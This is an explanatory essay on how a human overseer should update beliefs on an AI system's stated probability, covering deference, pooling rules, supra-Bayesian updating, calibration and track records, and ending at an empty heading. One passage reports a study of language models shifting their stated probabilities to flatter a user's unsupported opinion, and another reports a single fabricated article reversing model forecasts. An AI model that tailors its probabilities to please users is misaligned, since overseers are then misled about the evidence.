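# How to Update on an AI System's Stated Probability When Its Prior Is Unknown

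## What an overseer can do with a reported probability

Many AI systems state probabilities. Weather apps give the chance of rain, hospital software gives the chance that a patient has a disease, and a chat model will put a percentage on almost any claim if asked. The person who receives such a number usually has an opinion already and has to decide how much to change it. Philosophers and statisticians worked on this problem for human experts long before it arose for AI systems, and they developed most of the tools for it.

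Suppose a person overseeing an AI system (the overseer) thinks a supplier is 20% likely to miss a delivery date, and the system puts the probability at 60% (the report). What probability should the overseer now assign?

The overseer could defer to the AI and adopt its stated probability of 60%. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of someone who thinks rain is 20% likely, hears 40% from an expert and moves to 40%. If the same expert later says 30%, the person moves to 30%. The original 20% has no influence on the final probability. That is a lot to give up, though it makes sense if the expert knows everything the listener knows and more.

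A less drastic response is to average the two probabilities, so an overseer at 20% who receives a report of 60% moves to 40%. Averaging is the simplest kind of pooling, which means combining probabilities by a fixed formula without modelling how anyone reached them. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, start from a similar case, in which a reader gives a candidate 40% and finds a columnist giving 80%, and they argue against averaging. They object that the order in which someone reads two columns should not matter, and with averaging it can. Their two columns are about different candidates, but repeated averaging on a single claim has the same defect. An overseer at 20% who averages with a report of 60%, and then averages the result with a second system's 80%, ends at 60%, but would end at 55% by taking the 80% first.

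Pettigrew and Weisberg prefer to multiply the two probabilities for the claim, multiply the two against it, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. Their reader ends at about 73% instead of 60%. The overseer gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the claim and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 against it, which rescales to 27%. Two respectable formulas therefore give answers 13 points apart from the same two probabilities, and those probabilities alone don't show which formula to use.

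The remaining option is to treat the report as evidence, like a phone call from the supplier's warehouse. The overseer then asks how strongly the fact that this system reported 60% in this case bears on the claim. Statisticians call this supra-Bayesian updating, and the overseer's question has no answer yet. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out that when people do not know the process that generates an AI's recommendations, there is no unique Bayesian answer without further assumptions about that process.

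### Bayes' theorem in odds form

To see what is missing, it helps to work in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 60% is odds of 1.5. The prior is the probability someone gives the claim before taking in the evidence particular to the case, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With *H* for the claim and *E* for the evidence, Bayes' theorem reads:

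$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

This first example leaves out the AI system. The overseer thinks a delivery has a 20% chance of being late, then hears of a strike at the supplier's port. Strikes precede 30% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 3 gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 deliveries, 20 are late and 6 of those follow a strike, while 80 are on time and 8 of those follow a strike. So 6 of the 14 deliveries that follow a strike are late.

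The overseer can treat the system's report of 60% as evidence, just like the strike. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that number when the delivery will be late, divided by the probability of getting it when the delivery will be on time. The number affects the overseer's posterior only through those two probabilities. If a system says 60% whenever it has no relevant information, it gives that number equally often for late and on-time deliveries, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the overseer should stay at 20%. A report of 60% from a cautious system that almost never goes above 50%, and does so almost only when the delivery turns out to be late, could justify a posterior well above 60%. Roussos considers this a weakness of the approach, since it seems that one's own probability should be close to an expert's, and the approach doesn't guarantee that.

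Each of the earlier formulas assumes a likelihood ratio. An overseer who starts at 20% and adopts the system's reported 60% multiplies odds of 0.25 by 6. Averaging the two probabilities to get 40% multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and Pettigrew and Weisberg's rule multiplies them by 1.5, the reported odds. Each of these ratios might be right for some system, but none is right for all systems. Depending on where the system started, the correct answer can even fall below 20%, as the case of the two inspectors will show.

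Pettigrew and Weisberg do not dispute that anyone who can update on the report should do so, but they turn to formulas because people often can't. Few overseers could say how often a given system reports 60% for claims that turn out true, let alone for claims that turn out false.

### Calibration and informativeness

A track record seems like the obvious remedy. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability *x*, a share *x* of the claims given that probability turn out true. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Roussos links calibration to deference. Someone who knows that a forecaster is calibrated can project those frequencies onto new cases and treat the next 60% forecast like a known chance. Deferring to an expert without that knowledge means treating the expert *as if* calibrated.

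But a system can be calibrated without being informative. Informativeness is the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities differ between claims that turn out true and claims that turn out false. If one delivery in five is late, a system that always gives a 20% chance of lateness is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores all the evidence. The 20% is the base rate, the share of cases in the population in which the claim is true, so an overseer who already knows it learns nothing from the system's answer. Because the system gives the same answer for late and punctual deliveries, its likelihood ratio is always 1. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability" and informativeness "resolution". According to Zhu and Ebert, reliability concerns whether forecast probabilities "can be taken at face value", and resolution concerns whether the forecasts separate different situations.

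The usual measure of forecasting accuracy mixes the two. The Brier score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form for yes-or-no claims, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the claim comes true and 0.36 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25 either way. Siegert describes the score as a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has no penalty and no credit, and therefore scores *b*(1 − *b*).

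That can be a surprisingly good score. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran AI forecasters on 500 questions from prediction platforms, of which only 15% resolved "yes". A constant forecast of 15% scores 0.127 on that set. Their forecasters, in five versions with and without access to news, scored between 0.159 and 0.250, so every one of them lost to a constant. Their average forecasts ran from 33% to 49%, far too high for questions that mostly resolved "no". And yet they did separate the cases. Given one question that resolved "yes" and one that resolved "no", they put the higher number on the right one 71% to 75% of the time. An overseer who knew the base rate could learn something from these badly calibrated forecasters, after correcting for the inflation, and nothing at all from the constant that beat them. (The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so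 the scores are no guide to the best current systems.)

Even if the system has a good Brier score or a certificate of calibration, the overseer can't determine how far to update on its 60% without knowing how much of that figure comes from evidence about this supplier and how much from the system's prior.

### The system's prior

A person's prior is what they thought beforehand, but an AI system's prior needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the system believes anything. *BASIL* (2025), a study of flattery in language models, treats stated probabilities purely as outputs. If a model states 0.7, then 0.95 after a user voices an opinion without giving evidence, the output has changed for a bad reason, whatever is or isn't happening inside the model. A system's prior can be defined the same way, as the probability the system would state for the claim without the case-specific evidence.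 For the late delivery, that is the probability it would state before seeing the order, the emails or the news from the port.

This working definition assumes a good deal, above all that there is one stable number to find, which is doubtful for chat models. It also doesn't guarantee that the system updates from that number as Bayes' theorem requires. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate the theorem when they update on evidence in a conversation, though reasoning models that can run code come close to following it.

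Researchers can still use the definition. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method that, when no good historical data exist, asks a model for a prior in a separate call with no evidence visible. Further calls judge each piece of evidence on its own, and a fixed calculation combines the results. The method separates these steps because the common design has a model read everything at once and write a single forecast, so nobody can isolate what any one item contributed. The overseer's 60% comes from the common design. The model could have started at 55% and updated on weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, or started at 5% and updated on strong evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 28.

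It is hard to guess which, because several things that affect the number, including training, can't be seen in it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared openly available models with versions that had further training in following instructions. The instruction-trained versions often stated higher confidence in their answers, and their average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger, 0.29 against 0.19. Two systems could read the same evidence and state probabilities several points apart only because they were trained differently.

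The deployer's instructions, which the overseer usually never sees, can also affect how far a stated probability is from 50%. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to four models from 2024 under 38 prompts. Depending on the prompt, the forecasts were on average 12 to 20 percentage points from 50%. The prompt that told the models to reason in a Bayesian way produced the forecasts furthest from 50% and made them significantly less accurate.

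Newer models may be steadier. *Look It Up* (2025) reports that confidence scores from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across two equivalent wordings of the request. That is somewhat reassuring, but the wordings were near-synonyms, whereas Schoenegger and colleagues asked for different methods of reasoning. The correlation would also be just as high if one wording added ten points to every answer, a shift an overseer would need to know about.

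A model's stated probability also depends on the material it is given and how that material is phrased. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models in 15 configurations a short everyday scenario and then one extra sentence that made a conclusion more or less likely. The sentence moved the stated probability by 16 to 29 points on average in the expected direction. In 13 of the 15 configurations, the move was 2 to 9 points larger when the sentence was introduced with "here is something else you learned" than with "someone said that". Discounting hearsay is sensible, and Jhang makes no claim about how large the moves should have been. But an overseer who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which phrasing the model read.

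When a system searches for its own material, its stated probability also depends on what it retrieves. In Lu and Zhang's test, one model's average forecast on 500 questions was 33% without news and 49% with it, but its ability to tell the "yes" questions from the "no" questions hardly improved. Retrieved material can also sway much larger models. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that a single fabricated article can reverse most of the forecasts that disagreed with it.

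An overseer who runs the system can partly investigate what shaped a reported probability by asking the question again without the evidence or with different instructions. Someone who sees only the percentage can't run these checks.

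## A weather app that reports a 30% chance of a hurricane

Roussos begins with an example in which someone in London opens a weather app and sees, to their complete surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will strike the city on Thursday. London doesn't get hurricanes, so this person has probably never considered the possibility. What should they now believe?

A supra-Bayesian treats the app's report as one more observation. With *H* for the hurricane and *R* for the event that the app reports 30%, the posterior is

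$$P(H\mid R)=P(H)\times\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R)}$$

In words, the overseer multiplies their prior by the probability of this report if a hurricane is coming, and divides by the probability of getting the report at all. The report can come with or without a hurricane, so the divisor has two parts:

$$P(R)=P(R\mid H)\,P(H)+P(R\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)$$

Suppose the overseer's prior for a hurricane on any given Thursday is 1 in 100,000. They also think that if one were coming, the app would show exactly 30% 5% of the time. The posterior probability of a hurricane then depends on how often the app shows 30% when none is coming, because of a false alarm or a bad data feed. If that happens once in a million checks, the posterior is 33%. If it happens once in 10,000 checks, the posterior is 0.5%.

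### Morris's rule and the linear average

Roussos traces the name "supra-Bayesian" to a 1976 book by Keeney and Raiffa, but the approach is slightly older. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, Morris (1974) described his theory of consulting experts as the first that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The decision maker writes down what they know about the question and about the expert, then applies Bayes' theorem to the expert's opinion. They can use the same framework to work out what consulting the expert is worth.

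The hard part is the likelihood, the probability of each possible report given each possible truth. It is even harder when the expert gives a density, a curve that spreads probability over all the values a quantity could take. Few people could say how probable each possible curve is for each true wind speed. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that with a single calibrated expert, you can instead multiply the expert's density by your own, point by point, and rescale the result so that the area under it is one.

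For example, suppose the overseer's density for Thursday's strongest gust is a bell curve centred on 40 mph with a standard deviation of 10, and the app's is centred on 60 with the same spread. Their product is a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, which is narrower than either original. The narrowing is reasonable if the two curves are based on different evidence. If the overseer got their 40 mph from yesterday's version of the same forecast, they have counted some of the evidence twice.

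Morris's rule multiplies by the app's density, which treats the whole curve as evidence, as if the app had started with a flat prior over wind speeds. If the app started from London's climate records and the overseer used them too, the overseer counts those records twice. For yes-or-no claims, the rule becomes the multiplication that Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend, which is right for a source that started at 50%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes the same assumption. In its model, a fully trusting worker adds the logarithm of the AI's reported odds to the logarithm of their own, which is equivalent to that multiplication.

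Morris later derived a multiplicative rule from axioms so that decision makers would not have to assess a complicated likelihood. Two replies appeared in the same journal in 1986. *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* objected that one of the axioms makes the yes-or-no case conflict with the continuous one. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objected that the rule gives decision makers no way to express how their own assessment depends on the expert's, which seems to me the more damaging problem. To calibrate the expert properly, they still have to assess the complicated likelihood.

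Genest and Schervish found a different economy. Suppose the overseer can't supply a likelihood but can say what number they expect the system to report on average. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, worked out what Bayes' theorem still requires of such a person. Their consistency condition is that the possible posteriors must average out to the prior. Someone at 20% can't expect that hearing the report, whatever it turns out to be, will on average leave them at 30%. Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, restate the result for one source:

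$$P(H\mid \text{report of }x)=p+\lambda\,(x-\mu)$$

Here *p* is the overseer's prior, *μ* is the report they expect on average, and *λ* is a constant that sets how strongly they respond to a surprise. The formula has to be a straight line because the overseer has specified only the average of the reports. If the line curved, spreading the reports out around the same average would change the average posterior, and the condition would fail.

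An overseer whose own estimate is 20% might know that the system's numbers run high. They expect a report of 30% on average and set *λ* at 0.5. A report of 60% raises their estimate to 35%, and a report of 30% leaves it at 20%. A report of 20% lowers their estimate to 15% even though it matches their own opinion, because they expected a higher number.

Simple averaging sets *λ* to 0.5 and *μ* to the overseer's prior. So an overseer at 20% can justify averaging that with a report of 60% if they expected the system's reports to average 20%. To find *λ*, Masuda and Irie cite a result by West and Crosse that requires only what the overseer would believe after a report of 100% and after a report of 0%. In the example these beliefs are 55% and 5%, and the straight line between them gives the response to every other report. This is much easier than assessing a full likelihood. But an overseer who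 knows more about the system's reports than their average should use that knowledge, and the result will usually not be a straight line.

### Deference as a condition on the prior

Deference is also a special case of supra-Bayesian updating. The overseer defers if, for every number *x* that the source might report,

$$P(H\mid \text{report of }x)=x$$

On Genest and Schervish's line, that means setting *λ* to 1 and *μ* to the overseer's prior.

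DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, used this condition to define an expert as someone whose prediction you adopt unchanged as your own. He had the expert systems of 1980s AI in mind as well as people. In his view, deference makes sense if you believe the expert has all your relevant information, and perhaps more, and processes it as you would with the proper training. He added that one way to make sure the expert has your information is to tell them everything relevant you know. An overseer can often do that with a chat model, but they still have to judge how well the model processes what it reads.

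DeGroot points out that an overseer who plans to adopt whatever probability the system reports must have a prior equal to the average report they expect. If their prior is 20%, they must expect the reports to average 20%. The average forecasts in Lu and Zhang's test exceeded the base rate, and an overseer who knew by how much could not coherently plan to defer to those forecasters.

The restriction is severe for rare events. If the overseer in London gives a hurricane a prior of 1 in 100,000 and would believe a report of 30%, they must have put the chance of seeing that report, including through glitches and false alarms, at no more than about 1 in 30,000. Otherwise, the chance of a hurricane accompanied by that report would already exceed 1 in 100,000.

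Like calibration, the condition doesn't guarantee that a source is informative, since a source that always repeats the overseer's prior satisfies it. DeGroot argues that, among sources that merit deference, the best to consult is the one whose report the overseer finds hardest to predict.

### Roussos's objections

The most practical of Roussos's four objections to the supra-Bayesian model is the burden it puts on its users. They need a prior that covers many experts, every probability each expert could report for any of countless claims, and the ways those reports may depend on one another. Bayesians can reply that nobody has to do the calculations consciously, just as people catch balls without doing trigonometry. Roussos accepts this as a defence of a theory that interprets rational behaviour, but he wants guidance for policymakers, who need a procedure they can follow.

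Roussos also objects that people often have no prior to update. The calculation at the start of this section assigned the overseer probabilities for a hurricane in London and for the app's reporting 30%, but the person in his example had never thought about either. A defender might reply that such priors are standards for responding to evidence, so nobody needs to hold them as opinions. Roussos sees some merit in this reply but thinks it covers too little. Someone who learns of a possible hurricane should also worry about a car parked outside, and to account for that, the model requires earlier probabilities that connect hurricanes to everything else.

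The remaining objections concern experts who deserve trust. Roussos asks why the posterior should depend on the prior of an app user who knows little about hurricanes. He also objects, as mentioned earlier, that the reported number matters only through its likelihoods. If the app displayed a purple triangle with the same likelihoods, the user would reach the same posterior.

Bayesians regard this last feature as a strength, because the overseer conditions on this source having given this number in these circumstances, and so can use everything they know about the source. Roussos replies that when experts report within their own field and give no cause for suspicion, the number matters and assessing the expert makes a negligible difference.

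The hurricane is an awkward example for that answer, because a report of a 30% chance of a hurricane in London should make someone wonder whether the app is broken. In the calculation above, that doubt accounted for the difference between 33% and 0.5%. People who oversee AI systems also often have to assess the source and the claim together. The objections about burden and unawareness are harder to answer, because an overseer can't use likelihoods they don't have.

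### The report as a constraint

In Roussos's alternative, the report directly sets the new probability of the claim, and the person adjusts their other beliefs to fit. The report itself is no longer part of the probability model. He takes the idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who described someone inspecting a piece of cloth by candlelight. They come away 70% confident that it is green, 25% that it is blue and 5% that it is violet, but they can't name any proposition they learned for certain. Jeffrey's rule starts from those new probabilities and updates their other beliefs to match.

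Suppose an app gives a 60% chance of rain, and a cyclist thinks they have a 50% chance of being late for work if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If they adopt the app's 60%, their new probability of being late is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%, regardless of their earlier opinion about rain. The calculation works only if the report doesn't change the 50% or the 10%, a condition philosophers call rigidity.

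The model can also handle claims that the person had never considered. In Roussos's example, someone has thought only of rain and sunshine, at 50% each, and then hears of a 30% chance of a hurricane. They give the hurricane 30% and divide the remaining 70% in the old proportions, so rain and sunshine get 35% each. Experts can also report conditional probabilities. A woman with a 4% risk of ovarian cancer learns from a genetic counsellor that the risk is about 23% for people with a certain mutation, which one person in 1,000 carries. She adopts 23% as her risk if she has the mutation, but her estimate of her overall risk stays at about 4% until she gets her test results.

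Roussos acknowledges that the model's main limitation is disagreement between experts. If one expert reports a probability above 50% and another reports one below 60%, the person can adopt the range from 50% to 60%. If the reports contradict each other, the model provides no answer, and a person who defers to each expert in turn ends up with the last one's report.

An overseer faces a more basic problem, because the model idealises by assuming that the source deserves deference. Roussos defends this assumption even for experts who are not perfectly calibrated, arguing that we should still expect to do better by deferring than by keeping our priors. Whether we do better is an empirical question, and anyone who started from the base rate on Lu and Zhang's questions would not have done better by deferring.

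### Learning the likelihood ratio from a track record

An overseer with access to the system's past reports can estimate the likelihoods instead of guessing them. Suppose the system has answered 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Claim came true | Claim did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 200 | 800 |
| System reported 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Share with a report of 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

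The likelihood ratio of a 60% report is 0.20/0.05, or 4. An overseer with a prior probability of 20% has prior odds of 0.25, so the report raises their odds to 1, a probability of 50%. A second overseer has independent evidence that puts their prior at 10%. The report raises their odds from 0.11 to 0.44, a probability of about 31%.

Neither overseer needs to know whether the system started with a prior of 5% or 55%, or how well it weighed the evidence. Both factors affect how often the system reports 60% for true claims and for false ones, and the table already contains those frequencies.

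The table can be read by row or by column. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, distinguished the two readings. One starts from the forecast and asks how often the claim came true, which here gives 40 out of 80. This is the calibration reading, and it shows that the system's 60% reports were too high. The other starts from the outcome and asks how often the forecaster gave that number, which yields the two likelihoods. An overseer who has only the calibration figure can still recover the likelihood ratio if they know the base rate in the record. With *c* for the share of 60% reports that came true and *b* for the base rate,

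$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{c/(1-c)}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here that is 1/0.25, or 4 again. The formula also shows when the shortcuts work. If the 60% reports had been calibrated, the ratio would have been 1.5/0.25, or 6, and an overseer at 20% would have ended at exactly 60%. So deference to a calibrated source is right for someone whose prior matches the base rate in the record. If half the past claims had come true, the ratio would have been 1.5, as in the multiplication rule. (A base rate that differs between the record and the new case causes trouble of its own, which the clinician's case takes up.)

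The second overseer's 31% depends on conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, the overseer's evidence doesn't help predict the system's report. If the system had already taken that evidence fully into account, the overseer should end at 50% instead. We can't tell from the system's track record alone which case applies. The same problem arose in an experiment by Kovach and colleagues, where the AI recommended the correct answer in 82.5% of cases of one type and 70% of cases of the other. A recommendation of the first type therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.825/0.30, or 2.75. But they note that these rates give participants the Bayesian answer only if the recommendation is conditionally independent of what the participants saw for themselves.

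*Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) applies the same approach to six fisheries experts who had estimated the size of fish stocks as a share of their unfished size. The true answers were known, and the experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones. The paper treats the experts as "faulty or uncalibrated measurement devices", estimates how each one's error varied with the true value, and uses that to correct new assessments. The corrected assessments led to better estimates than the raw ones.

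*A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) compares correction with Cooke's Classical model, a widely used form of pooling that weights experts by their past performance. Cooke's model gives little weight to an expert with a consistent bias, even though a decision maker who corrected for the bias could make full use of that expert's judgement. Pooling is still more common in practice, which Hartley and French attribute to the difficulty of calculating the likelihood and the sensitivity of Bayesian methods to their inputs.

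### Enough similar questions and an unchanged source

The likelihood ratio of 4 is an estimate based on 40 true and 40 false claims. Its rough 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 6, so the posterior for the overseer who starts at 20% could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the record had only 100 questions, with 4 true and 4 false claims at 60%, the interval would run from 1.1 to about 15, and the posterior could be anywhere from 21% to 79%. An overseer with a short record can group nearby reports, such as those from 55% to 65%, but this treats them as equally strong evidence.

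The past questions must also resemble the new one. Perälä and colleagues require that the quantity mean the same thing in every case, and that the cases be similar enough for the experts' assessments to be consistent. A weather app's record on rain is weak evidence of how reliable its reports of hurricanes in London are, and London has had too few hurricanes to check those reports directly.

Tropical storm forecasts do have a track record. Every six hours, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center give the probability, in steps of 10%, that a disturbance will become a tropical cyclone within 48 hours and within seven days. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, checked 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The 48-hour forecasts were generally well calibrated. When the seven-day forecasts gave probabilities between 10% and 30%, cyclones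 formed more often than predicted. The effective sample is smaller than 664, because forecasters assess the same disturbance repeatedly and the season had only 13 tropical storms.

The center's forecasting also changed. It extended its longer forecast from five days to seven in 2023 and first used AI-based models in its real-time work in the 2025 season. One of them, from Google DeepMind, slightly outperformed the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead. As forecasters come to rely on such models, their 30% forecasts may come true more or less often than they did in the older record.

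With an AI system, the change can happen overnight, when the developer replaces the model or the deployer rewrites its instructions. The overseer can rebuild the record by asking the new version the old questions, which is quicker than waiting for new outcomes. But if the new model's training data include the answers, the rebuilt record will make its reports look far more informative than they are on questions that are still open.

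## Two inspectors and a marked marble

An overseer with no track record for a source can sometimes judge the strength of its report by working out what evidence the source must have seen. Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) describes a game where this can be done exactly. An urn holds 25 white marbles and 25 black ones. The organiser picks one at random, marks it with invisible ink, and puts it in a jar with nine other marbles taken at random from the urn. An inspector, who cannot tell which marble is marked, counts the colours in the jar and reports a probability that the marked marble is white.

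If the inspector reports 70%, the jar must hold seven white marbles and three black ones, because the marked marble is equally likely to be any of the ten. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore update on the jar's contents instead of the report. A jar with seven white marbles occurs 15.1% of the time if the marked marble is white and 6.5% of the time if it is black. The likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33, which is also the odds for a probability of 70%.

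The two numbers match only because half the marbles in the urn are white. The inspector started at 50%, which is odds of 1, so the reported odds come entirely from the jar. If 40 of the 50 marbles were white, the inspector would start at 80%, or odds of 4. Seven white marbles in the jar would still lead to a report of 70%, but the likelihood ratio would be 7/3 divided by 4, or about 0.58, so the same report would be evidence that the marked marble is black.

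### Dividing out the prior

The calculation works for any source that updates by Bayes' theorem. Its reported odds equal its prior odds times the likelihood ratio of whatever it saw, so

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{\text{reported odds}}{\text{source's prior odds}}$$

Dividing out the prior in this way recovers the strength of the evidence, though not the evidence itself.

Now add a second inspector. The organiser takes the jar back, returns the nine unmarked marbles to the urn, refills the jar with nine new ones and shows it to the second inspector, who hasn't heard the first report. Write *O*(*x*) for the odds of a probability *x*, let *r* be the prior that everyone shares, and let *y* and *z* be the two reports. A listener who hears both starts at the prior odds and multiplies by each likelihood ratio:

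$$O(\text{new})=O(r)\times\frac{O(y)}{O(r)}\times\frac{O(z)}{O(r)}=\frac{O(y)\,O(z)}{O(r)}$$

The combined odds are the product of the two reported odds, divided by the shared prior odds. The likelihood ratios can be multiplied because the two sets of nine marbles are conditionally independent given the colour of the marked one.

If the prior is 50%, two reports of 70% combine to give odds of 49/9, or about 84%. If the urn is 80% white, the same two reports give about 58%, because each inspector found evidence against the claim. If the urn is 70% white, neither inspector learned anything and the answer is 70%. Any weighted average of the two reports is 70%, whatever the urn contains.

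Weatherson's derivation applies beyond marbles, whenever the listener would defer to either inspector alone and the inspectors' evidence is conditionally independent. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues had already derived a more general version of the formula in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), where they gave the name "synergy" to results outside the range of the individual opinions. In an example they borrow from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dose asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion, and the colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, which seems absurd when a competent colleague has just agreed. Multiplying the odds raises the doctor's confidence above 99.8%.

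The basic rule in that paper is the multiplication that Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend, which treats a report of 50% as no evidence either way. Easwaran and colleagues call the report that counts as no evidence the break-even point, and they show how to move it. Friends in Southern California, where the sun shines on 80% of days, should use that prior as the break-even point and treat one another's forecasts of 80% as no evidence. A basketball fan who tends to be optimistic about the home team might have a break-even point of 60%, which corrects for the fan's bias. The listener can apply this correction without knowing where the bias comes from.

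### Linear and geometric pooling

Weighted averaging, or linear pooling, has a deeper problem than failing to reach 84%. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow imagines someone with two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. This person would adopt either forecast if they heard only that one, and would take a weighted average with fixed weights if they heard both. Gallow proves that this policy is incoherent unless the person is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

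Suppose Al and Bert each give either 1/3 or 2/3 as the probability of rain. If both give 1/3, the average is 1/3. A listener who hears only that Al gave 1/3 must also give rain a probability of 1/3. That probability is a weighted average of the listener's probabilities in two cases, one where Bert gives 1/3 and one where he gives 2/3. Since the weighted average is 1/3 and the listener's probability in the first case is 1/3, it must be 1/3 in the second case too. But the same reasoning, starting from Bert's 2/3, requires it to be 2/3 in that case. The listener can avoid this contradiction only by giving the disagreement a probability of zero.

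The general proof takes a few lines. Let *A* and *B* be the two forecasts. Someone who defers to Al and also averages must expect Bert's forecast, given Al's, to equal Al's on average, and the reverse must hold for Bert. It follows that the expected value of *AB* equals that of *A*² and also that of *B*², so

$$E[(A-B)^2]=E[A^2]-2E[AB]+E[B^2]=0$$

A squared difference can average zero only if it is always zero.

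The example with thirds assumes only that when two forecasters agree on a number, the listener should adopt it. It doesn't use the averaging weights. Gallow thinks this assumption is hard to deny and would rather give up deferring to both forecasters. The listener could defer to neither individually, or rank them and let one overrule the other.

The marble example suggests a different answer. Suppose the forecasters have conditionally independent evidence and everyone starts at 50%. Two forecasts of 2/3 then take the listener to 80%, while one of 2/3 and one of 1/3 leave the listener at 50%. If Al says 2/3, the probability that Bert says the same is 5/9, so the listener's opinion after hearing only Al is 5/9 of 80% plus 4/9 of 50%, which is 2/3. The listener can therefore defer to each forecaster alone without contradiction, provided that agreement between them counts as further evidence.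 Weatherson sees nothing irrational in being disposed to defer to two experts. I think the marble example is decisive for independent evidence, because the 84% comes from counting jars.

In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Wroński and Gyenis (2024) extend Gallow's result to a larger class of pooling methods. They also find it odd that the result's conditions make trust in one expert depend on the features of the other.

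Weatherson credits Bradley with an independent proof that linear averaging conflicts with supra-Bayesian updating. He also cites a result by Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak about a listener who defers to two experts across a range of questions. If the listener averages their probabilities, the listener and both experts can't all update on outside evidence by Bayes' theorem.

Easwaran and colleagues use two coins to show how averaging clashes with outside evidence. One person gives each coin a 1/3 chance of heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both treat the tosses as independent. If the first person learns that the first coin landed heads and then averages with the other person, they give the second coin a 1/2 chance of heads. If they average the two people's probabilities for the four possible results before learning about the first coin, they end at 5/9, because averaging has made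 the tosses look correlated.

Geometric pooling avoids these problems. For a yes-or-no claim with equal weights, it takes the square root of the product of the two odds. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) shows that it can reproduce the full Bayesian answer when the parties share a prior, each has learned something true, and each announces a probability for every possible state of the world.

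In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate the result with two coin tosses. Two people both start with a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed result. One then sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Together they have enough evidence to be certain of heads followed by tails. Geometric pooling gives that answer because it assigns a probability of zero to any result that either person has ruled out. Linear pooling still gives two heads and two tails a probability of 1/3 each, although one person has ruled out two tails and the other has ruled out two heads.

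Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that this is much of an argument for geometric pooling. Other formulas, such as one based on the harmonic mean, pass the same test. If the two people started from different priors, geometric pooling blends the priors too, which the listener may not want. And if someone announces a probability for every possible sequence of tosses, the listener can tell from the zeros what that person saw and update on it directly.

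A single report of 60% assigns no possibility a probability of zero, and in such cases geometric pooling understates the evidence. For example, it combines two reports of 70% into 70%. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe the loss exactly for opinions about a coin's bias. If one person has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and another has seen 30 in a different 100, pooling their opinions geometrically is equivalent to having seen 50 heads in 100 tosses instead of 100 in 200, which preserves the proportion but loses half the data. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) credits Dietrich with showing that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying them instead effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

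### Partly shared evidence

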